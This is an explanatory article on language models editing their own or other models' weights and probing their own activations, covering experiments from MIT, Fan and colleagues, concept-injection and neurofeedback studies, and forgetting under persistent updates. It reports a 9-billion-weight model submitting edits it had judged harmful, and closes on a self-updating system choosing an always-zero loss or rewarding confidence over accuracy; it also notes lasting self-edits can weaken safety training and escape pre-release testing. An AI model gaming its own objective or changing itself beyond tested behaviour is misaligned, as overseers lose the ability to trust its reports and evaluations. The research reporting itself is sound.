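On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's CSAIL published an experiment in which a language model changed another model's weights without an optimiser, an approach they call weight-space programming. According to the Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from IT之家, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python environment where it could read and overwrite the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. Astra could also have the small model answer practice problems, in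 up to 50 rounds.

The small model mostly failed by repeating itself. In 85 of the first 96 test answers, it kept generating text until it reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the hidden states that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were writing, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

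| Measure | Before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500, stopped by the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions), correct | 21.0% | 62.3% |

On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell by 60 points while the share of correct answers rose by 40, so newly finished answers could account for the whole gain. An experiment on another small model, Gemma 3 270M, supports this reading. Gemma rarely got stuck in loops, and Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

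Astra did create new abilities in much simpler networks. It wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch, and it could identify which game a network played, such as Pong or Breakout, from the weights alone. But a designer can work out on paper what a network needs to follow a ball, and nobody knows how to do the same for algebra in a language model.

Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the MIT team released its prompts, Astra's replies, the code, the test results and the edited networks, which makes the evidence unusually easy to inspect. However, the experiment is not self-modification, because the editor was a different and far more capable model than the one it changed.

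### A model given its own weights

Two weeks later, Fan and colleagues reported an experiment in which Qwen3.5-27B was both the editor and the model being edited. At the start of each session, the model answers 256 practice math problems. Their framework then gives it the graded answers, the share of answers that ran out of tokens, and the share of finished answers that were right.

From then on, the model writes a short rationale and takes one action per turn. It can run Python code up to 200 times to read or replace weights. It can also request up to 20 runs of the network, to answer practice problems or to return hidden states for texts of its choice. Fan and colleagues call each request a forward pass, although one request can produce hundreds of complete answers.

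To find out whether an edit helps, the model can request a paired test, in which it answers the same problems with and without the edit, using the same random seeds. In one test of 39 problems, with three answers to each, 14 answers were right only with the edit and 4 only without it, for an estimated gain of (14 − 4) / 117, or 8.5 percentage points. Using the same seeds should remove some of the randomness from the comparison but not all of it, because the software doesn't reproduce its output exactly.

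As with the small Qwen model, unfinished answers were the main problem. In a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5% of the diagnostic answers reached the limit before finishing, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. In another session, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, one answer repeated the same four sentences until it reached the limit. The model requested and compared its hidden states for that answer, and found that they returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens.

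### Weakening one direction

The framework supplies a small function for removing part of a direction from a matrix:

W ← W − α·uuᵀW

W is a matrix through which a layer writes into the hidden state, u is a vector of length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying the layer's output by uᵀ measures how far the output points along u. Multiplying that number by u gives the part of the output that lies along u, and the edit subtracts a fraction α of that part.

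Suppose a layer outputs (5, 5) and u is (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. With α = 0.05, the edit subtracts 0.05 × 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.21, 0.28), which leaves (4.79, 4.72). The component along u falls 5% to 6.65, and the part of the output at right angles to u is unchanged. Because the edit changes W, it applies to every later input without extra computation.

To find a useful u, the model averaged the hidden states of answers that finished and, separately, of answers that ran out of tokens, then used the direction from one average to the other. It first edited layers 56 and 48, near the top of the 64-layer stack, where the two averages differed most. In nearly all of its tests, these edits did harm. It then moved to layer 8, computed the direction from 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5% of it from the layer's two output matrices.

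This edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. The gain was statistically significant in Fan and colleagues' test (p = 0.038), but it amounts to 42 more correct answers out of 3,920.

### Eight more sessions

A revised procedure produced larger gains. The framework now tests an edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not use during the session, before the model decides whether to submit the edit. The model can also compare up to four edits in one request. The table lists the first eight sessions, with changes in percentage points. The time-step bias and the decay rate both control how quickly a delta-rule layer's memory fades.

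| Session | Edit | Reserved problems | Decision | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed in the last layer | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 4 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 5 | Log decay rate raised by 0.5 in 1 layer | +0.2 | Withdrew | |
| 6 | Log decay rate lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | |
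| 7 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 delta-rule layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

The edit in session 2 uses the same formula, but with α = 5. In the example, that would change the component along u from 7 to 7 − 35 = −28, so the layer would write four times as much in the opposite direction. The change is drastic, but the model limited it to one direction in one layer.

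Session 8 produced the best edit, which raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the gated delta rule, a higher time-step bias lowers α, the share of the old memory that survives each token. The model's explanation was that faster decay keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. This is plausible, since a memory full of a repeated sentence could encourage further repetition, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't confirm it.

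The edit adds the same number to one kind of setting throughout the network. A person could have found it by trying a few values. Comparing the model with a blind search that uses the same number of tests would show how much the model's reasoning contributed.

Both large gains seem to come from answers that now finish. In the original model, 33.6% of answers ran out of tokens, compared with 28.8% after the edit from session 2 and 26.1% after the one from session 8. If we divide the share of correct answers by the share that finished, we get about 86% in all three cases. The edited models got more answers right because they completed more of them, and the completed answers were no more likely to be right. (The additional answers may have been to harder problems, in which case a constant 86% could hide a small improvement.)

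The test on reserved problems was a poor guide to the size of these gains. The model submitted session 8's edit, its best, on the basis of a 2.5-point gain on this test. But the test had shown the same gain for session 1's edit, which turned out to do almost nothing. The test had a standard error of 1.2 points and allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 in the final evaluation.

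The eight sessions differed only in their random seeds. Each started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the last one, so the gains didn't build on each other. Fan and colleagues describe the accuracy of "the model in use" as only rising over the sessions, but three edits of different quality would appear in ascending order one time in six by chance.

### Repairing a damaged copy

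An unsuccessful session could mean that the model edits badly or that no simple edit could fix the failure. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault with a known cause. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of the problems. They had the undamaged model edit the copy and told it only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

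The model first guessed, wrongly, that the fault lay in the earliest layers. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other matrix it checked. The model wrote code that limited every weight to 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others.

This raised accuracy on 200 held-out problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the damaged matrix would have reached 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The repair also improved accuracy on image tasks, which the session had not used. Across six sets of image problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original model 84.3%.

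The repaired rows do not resemble the original ones, so the model did not recover the lost values. Once it had found the right matrix, it only needed to make the noise much smaller. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise in the same rows and found that noise at 20 times the normal spread of the weights did no measurable harm. The repair left no value in those rows larger than about 10 times that spread.

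The achievement was therefore mostly in diagnosing the fault, which was extreme enough for a simple statistic to reveal. The diagnosis also came from an undamaged model. A model with this damage could not have repaired itself, because it could not solve any of the problems, let alone run a session.

### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to 2-, 4- and 9-billion-weight models from the same family. None improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

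The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that failed nine times out of ten, and at one point described itself as a text model without weights it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and tried other guessed changes. In all 17 of its paired tests, the edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40–50% of the problems. The model still kept adding changes, to as many as 240 weight tensors (matrices and other blocks of weights), before withdrawing them all at the end.

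The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, then submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite one's own weights "emerges with scale", but their comparison does not clearly show this. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and the largest model did not improve itself under those conditions either. It withdrew its edit after a broader test showed almost no benefit. Its successful sessions used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests.

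The largest model did use evidence better. It noticed when an edit had failed and changed its approach, while the smaller ones kept guessing. Fan and colleagues say that scale mainly improved "the experiment around the edit". Debugging software takes much the same skill, so that skill may improve as models get better at programming, even if nobody trains them to edit weights.

### Whether the wall is only a limit of tools

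Fan and colleagues attribute the separation between training and inference to today's tools rather than to the nature of intelligence. They have a point about the tools, since the model needed no new architecture to edit its weights, and each of the sessions behind the largest gains ran on one GPU in a few hours. Once people gave the model access to its weights and a way to test changes, it used them with some success.

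But the framework supplied much more than access. People chose mathematics as the goal and provided problems with reference answers. The opening report highlighted answers that ran out of tokens, and the model was instructed to make an edit that would reduce this failure. The framework also included the function for weakening a direction. The model chose the layer, direction and strength, which is a substantial part of the decision, but people had largely set up the problem.

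The reference answers are the hardest of these to replace. A model can count unfinished answers without help, and doing so would have identified the problem here. But it needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones to check whether an edit has made the finished answers worse. In mathematics, it can use practice problems with known answers. Most user requests don't come with known answers, and better tools for editing weights wouldn't provide them.

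The experiments also don't show how far this kind of editing can go, because they cover only one family of models and, in the sessions on undamaged weights, one main failure. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. Two earlier sessions under a version of the revised procedure ended without a submitted edit.

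Fan and colleagues open their paper with a 1947 remark by Alan Turing, who proposed letting a machine alter its own instructions so it could learn from experience. The Rio Times points out that Turing then added, "but this of course does not get us very far."

### What gradients would add

A paired test measures the effect of one complete edit, so even with four edits per request, 20 requests allow at most 80 comparisons. One backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to each of the 27 billion weights. These slopes don't show which large change would work best, but they would narrow the search considerably.

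A gradient would also help identify which differences between hidden states affect the model's behavior. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and unfinished answers differ from finished ones by (4, 1) on average. If only the second coordinate affects whether the model stops, the gradient might be (0, 0.5). The direction between the averages, scaled to length 1, is about (0.97, 0.24). An edit along that direction would mostly change the first coordinate, which doesn't affect stopping but may matter for something else. A similar mismatch could explain why edits to the late layers, where the averages differed most, did so badly.

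There is no obvious loss to minimize, though. Whether the model finishes an answer depends on which tokens it samples, so training on that objective would require something like a policy gradient and many sampled answers. The software could instead raise the probability of ending the reasoning at points where the model has already found the right answer. But gradient steps on that loss might teach the model to stop early on every problem, which Fan and colleagues' instructions forbid.

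A gradient computed at the original weights would also poorly predict the effect of a change as large as the reversal in session 2. A model that reasons about its weights can try such changes and discard those that fail tests.

Gradients have a clearer advantage in adding knowledge. SEAL's adapters store facts from passages the model couldn't answer questions about before, because backpropagation computes how to change thousands of weights to make those facts more probable. The edits by GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.5-27B mainly helped language models finish answers they could already produce. A model writing a new fact by reasoning alone would have to work out suitable values for all those weights itself.

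The two approaches could be combined by adding a backward pass to the actions available in a session like Fan and colleagues'. The model would choose the text, the loss and the layers, an optimiser would compute the step, and a paired test would help the model decide whether to keep it. At 4 bytes per weight, a plain gradient step on all 27 billion weights would need 108 GB plus activations. A single H200 could probably handle this for texts of moderate length if activations were recomputed, and a step on a few layers would need much less memory. The framework's Python session currently runs on a CPU and blocks any code that computes gradients, so engineers would have to add the backward pass as a separate service.

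## What models can detect and control in their own activations

A model that could request a gradient step would still have to choose which state to change and recognise whether the change had helped. Fan and colleagues' model read its hidden states through code, but any program with the same tools could have read them just as well. Other researchers have tested models without tools and found that some can detect a large change the researchers make to their activations, though they fail on most attempts. When the text stays fixed, models have little or no measurable control over their own activations.

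### Concept injection

In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a known concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects anything and, if so, what. Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) used this method on nine Claude models from Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Suppose a hidden state of two numbers is (3, 1) for "bread" and averages (1, 1) for other words. The vector for "bread" is then (2, 0), and adding it at strength 2 changes a hidden state of (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2).

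The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to write the concept's name, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

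Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Models often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones produced garbled text or answers only about the injected concept. For models with only pretraining, the success rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate.

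Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. One was that the vectors made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Another was that the model claimed a detection just to have a reason to mention the concept. With a revised prompt that let it talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

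Success depended heavily on what the model had to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave 2 answers out of 50 that suggested it had detected the concept. It detected random vectors, which represent no particular concept, in 9 of 100 trials, even though they were about four times as strong as the usual injections. A gradient step can make thousands of small changes that match no single word, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would notice one.

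### Checking an output against earlier activations

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier activations to judge its own output. He forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often called the word intentional. Injecting it after the reply did not have this effect.

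The judgment therefore depended on stored activations as well as the visible text. This could help a model recognise an unintended change, but it would also make self-modification harder to check, because a model that altered its stored activations would be altering some of the evidence it uses to judge what it had intended.

### Using an injection in a task

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the model that half the trials are controls. The paper scores whether the model detects an injection separately from whether it identifies the concept. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) lists other 2026 studies in which models recognised noise in their activations or recovered from vectors researchers had added.

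Informal experiments on five open models in 2026 tested whether models could learn from or reason about an injection. With labelled examples in the prompt, the models learned to report whether an injection was in an early, middle or late layer, and the better ones could also classify its strength. In a harder task, a model had to add two numbers, then double the sum if it detected a particular injected emotion, while ignoring other injected concepts. The best models did this fairly well, although one of them was much better with anger and joy than with fear and disgust.

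The addition task is more demanding than naming a concept, because a tendency to say "anger" would not double a sum. But the network may process an injected vector much as it processes information from a word in the prompt. Lindsey found that models could name an injected word and still copy the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply confuse the injected word with the text. However, none of these tasks required the model to work out which internal state had caused a mistake.

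### Neurofeedback without a gradient

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to Llama and Qwen models:

1. The model processes a sentence about a moral or immoral act, and software averages one layer's hidden states over the sentence.
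2. The software projects this average onto a chosen direction. If the average is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
3. Sentences with scores above the median get the label 1, and the others get 0. The prompt shows the model up to 256 sentences with their labels.
4. The model then either predicts the label of a new sentence or tries to produce activations that match a requested label. In one version of the control task it writes its own sentence, and in the other the software supplies the sentence.

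One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The models were best at reporting and controlling the moral direction. They did better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones, and larger models generally had more control. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its score on the moral direction beyond the normal range. Control was much weaker when the software supplied the sentence.

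Ji-An and colleagues also measured precision by comparing a prompt's effect on its target direction with its average effect on all the directions tested. The target moved more than average for components up to the 32nd, but less than average for the 128th and 512th. From this they estimate that models can control between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small part of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components. Even for high-ranking components, the prompt aimed at a component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

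All of this control happens in ordinary forward passes, without changing the weights. Attention carries information from the labelled examples and the instruction into the hidden states of the new sentence. The model receives only labels, whereas a gradient would give a separate slope for every number in the hidden state.

Lindsey tested more direct control by asking models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations resembled the word's concept vector more closely than when they were told not to think about it, and offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance disappeared by the final layer, so it had little effect on the text. The models did control their activations, but the prompt named the target. Lindsey suspects that this control uses the same mechanism as following an instruction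 to write about a topic.

### Keeping the text fixed

A model can succeed at neurofeedback without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and the new sentence will produce the desired activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that Ji-An and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out. Giving the model a sentence instead of letting it write one doesn't fully solve the problem, because the hidden states may still reflect the sentence the model was preparing to write.

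Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples and told four models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it without knowing what it measured. In some sessions the score increased as activations moved toward a trait such as positive sentiment, and in others it increased as they moved away from it. A model that can control its activations should move them in opposite directions under the two scores. But in the middle layer, with sentences from a sentiment dataset, the activations became more positive under both, and even when the scores were random.

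Across all models, layers and datasets, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. That is more than chance would explain, but the effects were concentrated in one dataset and one model, and all were smaller than half a standard deviation, or a comparable threshold for the models' own reports. The test may be too hard to reveal a weak ability. If the sentence never changes, the score may vary too little for the model to learn what raises it.

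Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences and scored them using another model's activations, to separate writing skill from access to activations. They used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the text. On a scale where 100 points separate very low-scoring from very high-scoring ordinary sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they could have learned which sentences worked from the scores alone.

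In a second experiment, ten models processed a fixed sentence for 30 turns. Baldelli and colleagues corrected for drift with random scores, then compared sessions in which the model tried to raise the score with sessions in which it tried to lower it. By the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap between the two, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, it was no larger than 0.2 in either direction. Telling the two Qwen models how the software computed the score made no difference.

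Since the sentence was the same in both kinds of session, the three positive results are fairly good evidence of some control over activations. Baldelli and colleagues do not know where this control comes from, and they can't rule out that the random scores affected the two kinds of session differently. The effect is tiny. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights using code, which let it make much larger and more precise changes.

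### Giving a model its gradient as input

In these experiments, the model tries to affect a score without receiving the gradient that would indicate how. *What does a gradient feel like?* (Africa, 2026) proposes feeding a model the loss gradient on its own activations and training it to describe the correction.

A gradient near the top of the network is fairly easy to interpret. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, "London" 0.7 and "Berlin" 0.1, and the correct word is "Paris". The gradient for the final hidden state is then −0.8 × W_Paris + 0.7 × W_London + 0.1 × W_Berlin, by the output-layer formula given earlier. Subtracting a multiple of this gradient from the hidden state makes "Paris" more likely and "London" less likely. Gradients at lower layers are harder to interpret because more layers separate them from the output. *Backward Lens* (2024) translates the gradients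 of MLP weights into words, but people interpret the result, rather than the model.

Africa proposes using the activation gradient at one layer, because it has the same number of dimensions as the hidden state, whereas the gradient for all the weights is far too large to use as an input. The experiment would have four stages:

1. Software computes the gradient for a prompt and its correct answer.
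2. It applies the gradient to the hidden state temporarily and records which words become more or less likely.
3. A stronger model turns this shift into a short description, such as a correction from the UK to France.
4. A small added network feeds the gradient into the original model's activations, and training teaches the model to produce the description.

A proposed test would check whether the model uses the gradient rather than guessing from the prompt. Software would inject a gradient from a history error while the model was working on a biology question. If the model uses the gradient, it should describe a correction to a historical date. Africa reports no results for this test, and none seem to have appeared since.

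Even a positive result would be ambiguous. The injected gradient could make words about history more likely, and the model could base its description on those words, as it might with any concept vector. The added network could also learn to do most of the translation itself. Training a different model to interpret the same gradients would help show whether the original model has any advantage.

Reading a gradient would not let a model compute or apply one, and the model would still need a source for the correct answer. But a model that could predict the effect of an update might be able to reject a bad one before it took effect. It would then make part of the choice that engineers make in the systems described in earlier sections.

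### Access to internal states or inference

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether models that describe themselves correctly are using their internal states or inferring the answer from text and training. In an example from Aoki and colleagues, a model correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues later found that such reports followed the style of the text. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text. Training can also supply correct answers. Lindsey points out that a model may describe itself as a transformer because it learned to do so, without inspecting its internal states.

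Researchers can test whether a model has access to its internal state by changing that state while leaving the text alone. Concept injection does this. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) does too, after first having models classify their own internal states from labelled examples. Changing those states directly changed the models' reports, which would not happen if the models relied only on patterns in the text. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

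Another approach is to test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues found in *Looking Inward* that it does, and that its predictions also changed when they modified its behaviour. Song and colleagues object that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage after controlling for similarity.

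The same objection may apply to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which found that trained models generally explain their own computations better than other models do. Another model has to learn to interpret representations that the explained model already uses.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal states. In the injection trials, the prompt was the same whether or not there was an injection, and the model reported the injection before its own text could reveal the concept. But the results don't show that models have a general ability to inspect their activations. Lindsey suggests that a narrow mechanism for detecting unusual activity could explain the results, and notes that models may make up the descriptions they give of their experience. Even if a model can detect that a state is unusual, it may not know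 whether changing that state would improve its answer.

### What would show a useful choice

In all of these tests, people pick the internal state, and the model only has to detect or change it. A test of whether a model can choose useful changes would let the model pick the change. Suppose a model has answered a problem incorrectly, and software can take one gradient step at any of eight layers. The software tries each step on a separate copy of the model and records which one most improves answers to new problems of the same kind. The model has to pick a layer without seeing these results.

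The model would pick the best layer by chance in about 12 or 13 of 100 trials. If it did so in 40 trials, and an outside model with the same text did so in only 15, that would suggest the model's own activations had informed its choice. If the outside model also reached 40, the choice would still be useful, but it could come from general knowledge about neural networks. The test would also need to compare the model with a fixed rule that always picks the same layer, because one layer might be best for most problems. Saka's weight updates, for example, worked better in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

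A second test would check whether the model recognises the result. The software would apply the chosen step in some trials, a random vector of the same size in others, and nothing in the rest. Before writing any answers, the model would have to say which had happened and whether its answers would improve. Researchers would judge the improvement against known correct answers, because a step that changes a model's activations can also change how it rates its own work.

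A working system might not need this kind of access. Fan and colleagues' model used code to compare numbers and find a damaged matrix, then measured the effects of its edits with paired tests. But a long conversation contains thousands of tokens, each with a hidden state at every layer, and testing a change to every state would take too long. A model that could tell even roughly which states mattered would have fewer to test.

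## Forgetting, drift and oversight when changes persist

Most systems that update a model during inference discard the change after one document or answer. Keeping it would let the model build on what it has learned, but damage would also accumulate. A lasting update can overwrite older abilities, reinforce mistakes or weaken safety training. The tests that developers ran before release also would not cover the changed model.

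### Why a step on new data can undo old learning

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ fixed at 2, the small network from the first section gives the correct output of 3 for x = 3. A new example asks for an output of 2 at x = 1. One step on the new example raises w₁ to 0.7 and the old example's loss from 0 to 0.72. At w₁ = 0.7, the gradient is −1.2 for the new example and 7.2 for the old one, so a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Another step on the new example alone lowers its loss from 0.18 to 0.06 and raises the old loss to 1.84.

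With many weights, a small step on new data changes the old loss by about −η times the dot product of the new and old gradients. If the new gradient is (2, 1), the old one is (−1, 1) and η is 0.1, the dot product is −1 and the old loss rises by about 0.1. If the old gradient were (1, 1), the dot product would be 3 and the same step would lower the old loss by about 0.3. The formula is only approximate. The first step on w₁ raised the old loss even though the old gradient was zero, because the step was a sizeable move away from a minimum.

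The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the small network, training on both examples settles at w₁ = 0.55, with outputs of 1.1 and 3.3. This prevents most of the forgetting, but also most of the learning, because one weight can't fit both examples. If the network also has a trainable constant c, so that h = w₁·x + c, then w₁ = 0.25 and c = 0.75 fit both exactly. Replay therefore works well only when the model has enough capacity to fit the new material along with the old.

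Weight penalties reduce forgetting without needing the old data. They pull each weight back towards its old value, more strongly for weights that matter more to earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. In the small network, a penalty of 18(w₁ − 0.5)² gives the same answer as replay because it happens to equal the old example's loss. In a real network, such a penalty matches the old loss only near the old weights.

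Removing an adapter restores the original model, but the adapter still changes the output for old inputs while it is in use.

### How much current models forget

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared replay and adapters on a model with 205 million weights. They trained it on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at general text. LoRA taught it less mathematics and caused more forgetting. The model forgot least when training also penalised any difference between its next-token probabilities on replayed text and those of a frozen copy of itself. Text the model had generated worked as well for this as its real training data.

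Chat models can produce replay text too. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it wrote passages resembling its original training data, such as the start of a medical paper. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. With the penalty on self-generated text, the model lost almost none of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. A deployed model could therefore generate its own replay data, but the software would need to keep a frozen copy of the model for comparison and process the replayed text as well as the new text.

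Replay did not help models with no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. When trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, the same model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to serve. If the result holds for larger models, the models that take the least compute to update may also forget the most.

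*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting caused by training methods that developers use in practice. For almost 30 combinations of model and training method, it counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, with a correction for lucky guesses. Average scores can hide such losses, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others keeps the same score. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Measured forgetting was high in some models trained narrowly on code, partly because they no longer followed the answer format. Averaging the old and new weights did not reliably reduce forgetting.

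These results suggest that catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier knowledge, is less inevitable in modern models than in the toy networks of 35 years ago, although Transformer describes it as no less so. But the models in Harmon and colleagues' study learned from large, prepared datasets. Learning from one conversation at a time is closer to Saka's experiment, in which writing 30 facts into the weights sharply lowered the GSM8K score.

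### Thousands of edits in a row

Research on knowledge editing shows what happens when small changes accumulate. To change a fact such as who a country's president is, the software treats an MLP matrix as a memory and the activation at the country's name as a key. It uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model produce the new president's name. It then solves for a weight change that stores this vector under the key while changing the values for a sample of older keys as little as possible.

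Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 such edits one at a time. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, two established methods had failed by about 2,000 edits, and the model had become much worse at classifying the sentiment of a sentence. When they solved for all 10,000 edits together, the model still worked.

They attribute this to the weights drifting too far. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the maximum possible drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects the keys of earlier ones, the maximum grows only logarithmically, so after 10,000 edits it is about ten times what it was after one. For the joint solution, it does not grow. These are worst cases, but the measured drift followed the same order.

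The joint solution can also be reached one edit at a time, with this update:

W ← W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

This is the delta rule with the matrix λA⁻¹ in place of a fixed step size. The matrix A summarises the keys stored so far, so the update takes smaller steps in directions that earlier keys use. The method has to compute keys and targets from the original weights, so it must keep a copy of those weights. The table shows its results on Qwen3-8B for two sets of facts.

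| Measure | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, original wording | 98.8% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| New fact, rephrased | 54.4% | 49.0% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Unrelated prompts unchanged | 11.3% | 8.8% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all three editing measures, but the third row seems inconsistent with that. If the score was calculated as defined, the edited model changed its answers to most unrelated prompts, and had already done so after 1,000 edits. The MMLU score hardly moved, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

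Other methods also delay the collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general abilities depend heavily on the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, and that repeated edits disrupt these directions. Protecting them preserved much of the models' general ability over up to 20,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead changes the training material, presenting new facts in stories and training the model to reason with them. Over five successive batches, the model forgot a modest amount from earlier batches and lost nothing on MMLU. This fits Saka's finding that the objective matters a great deal, though five batches are a much milder test than 10,000 separate edits.

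### Rewarding confidence instead of accuracy

In knowledge editing, a person decides what the right answer is. A system that chose its own loss could pick one that is always zero, so every update would count as a success. Less obviously, it could choose to reduce its own uncertainty, as in one of Ulmer's tests, and become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. The model answers each problem several times, and software rewards the answers that match the most common one. Suppose the model answers three times, each time giving A with probability p = 0.6 and B otherwise. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows that the average push towards A is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), or 0.048 here. The push is positive whenever A is more likely than B, even if A is wrong.

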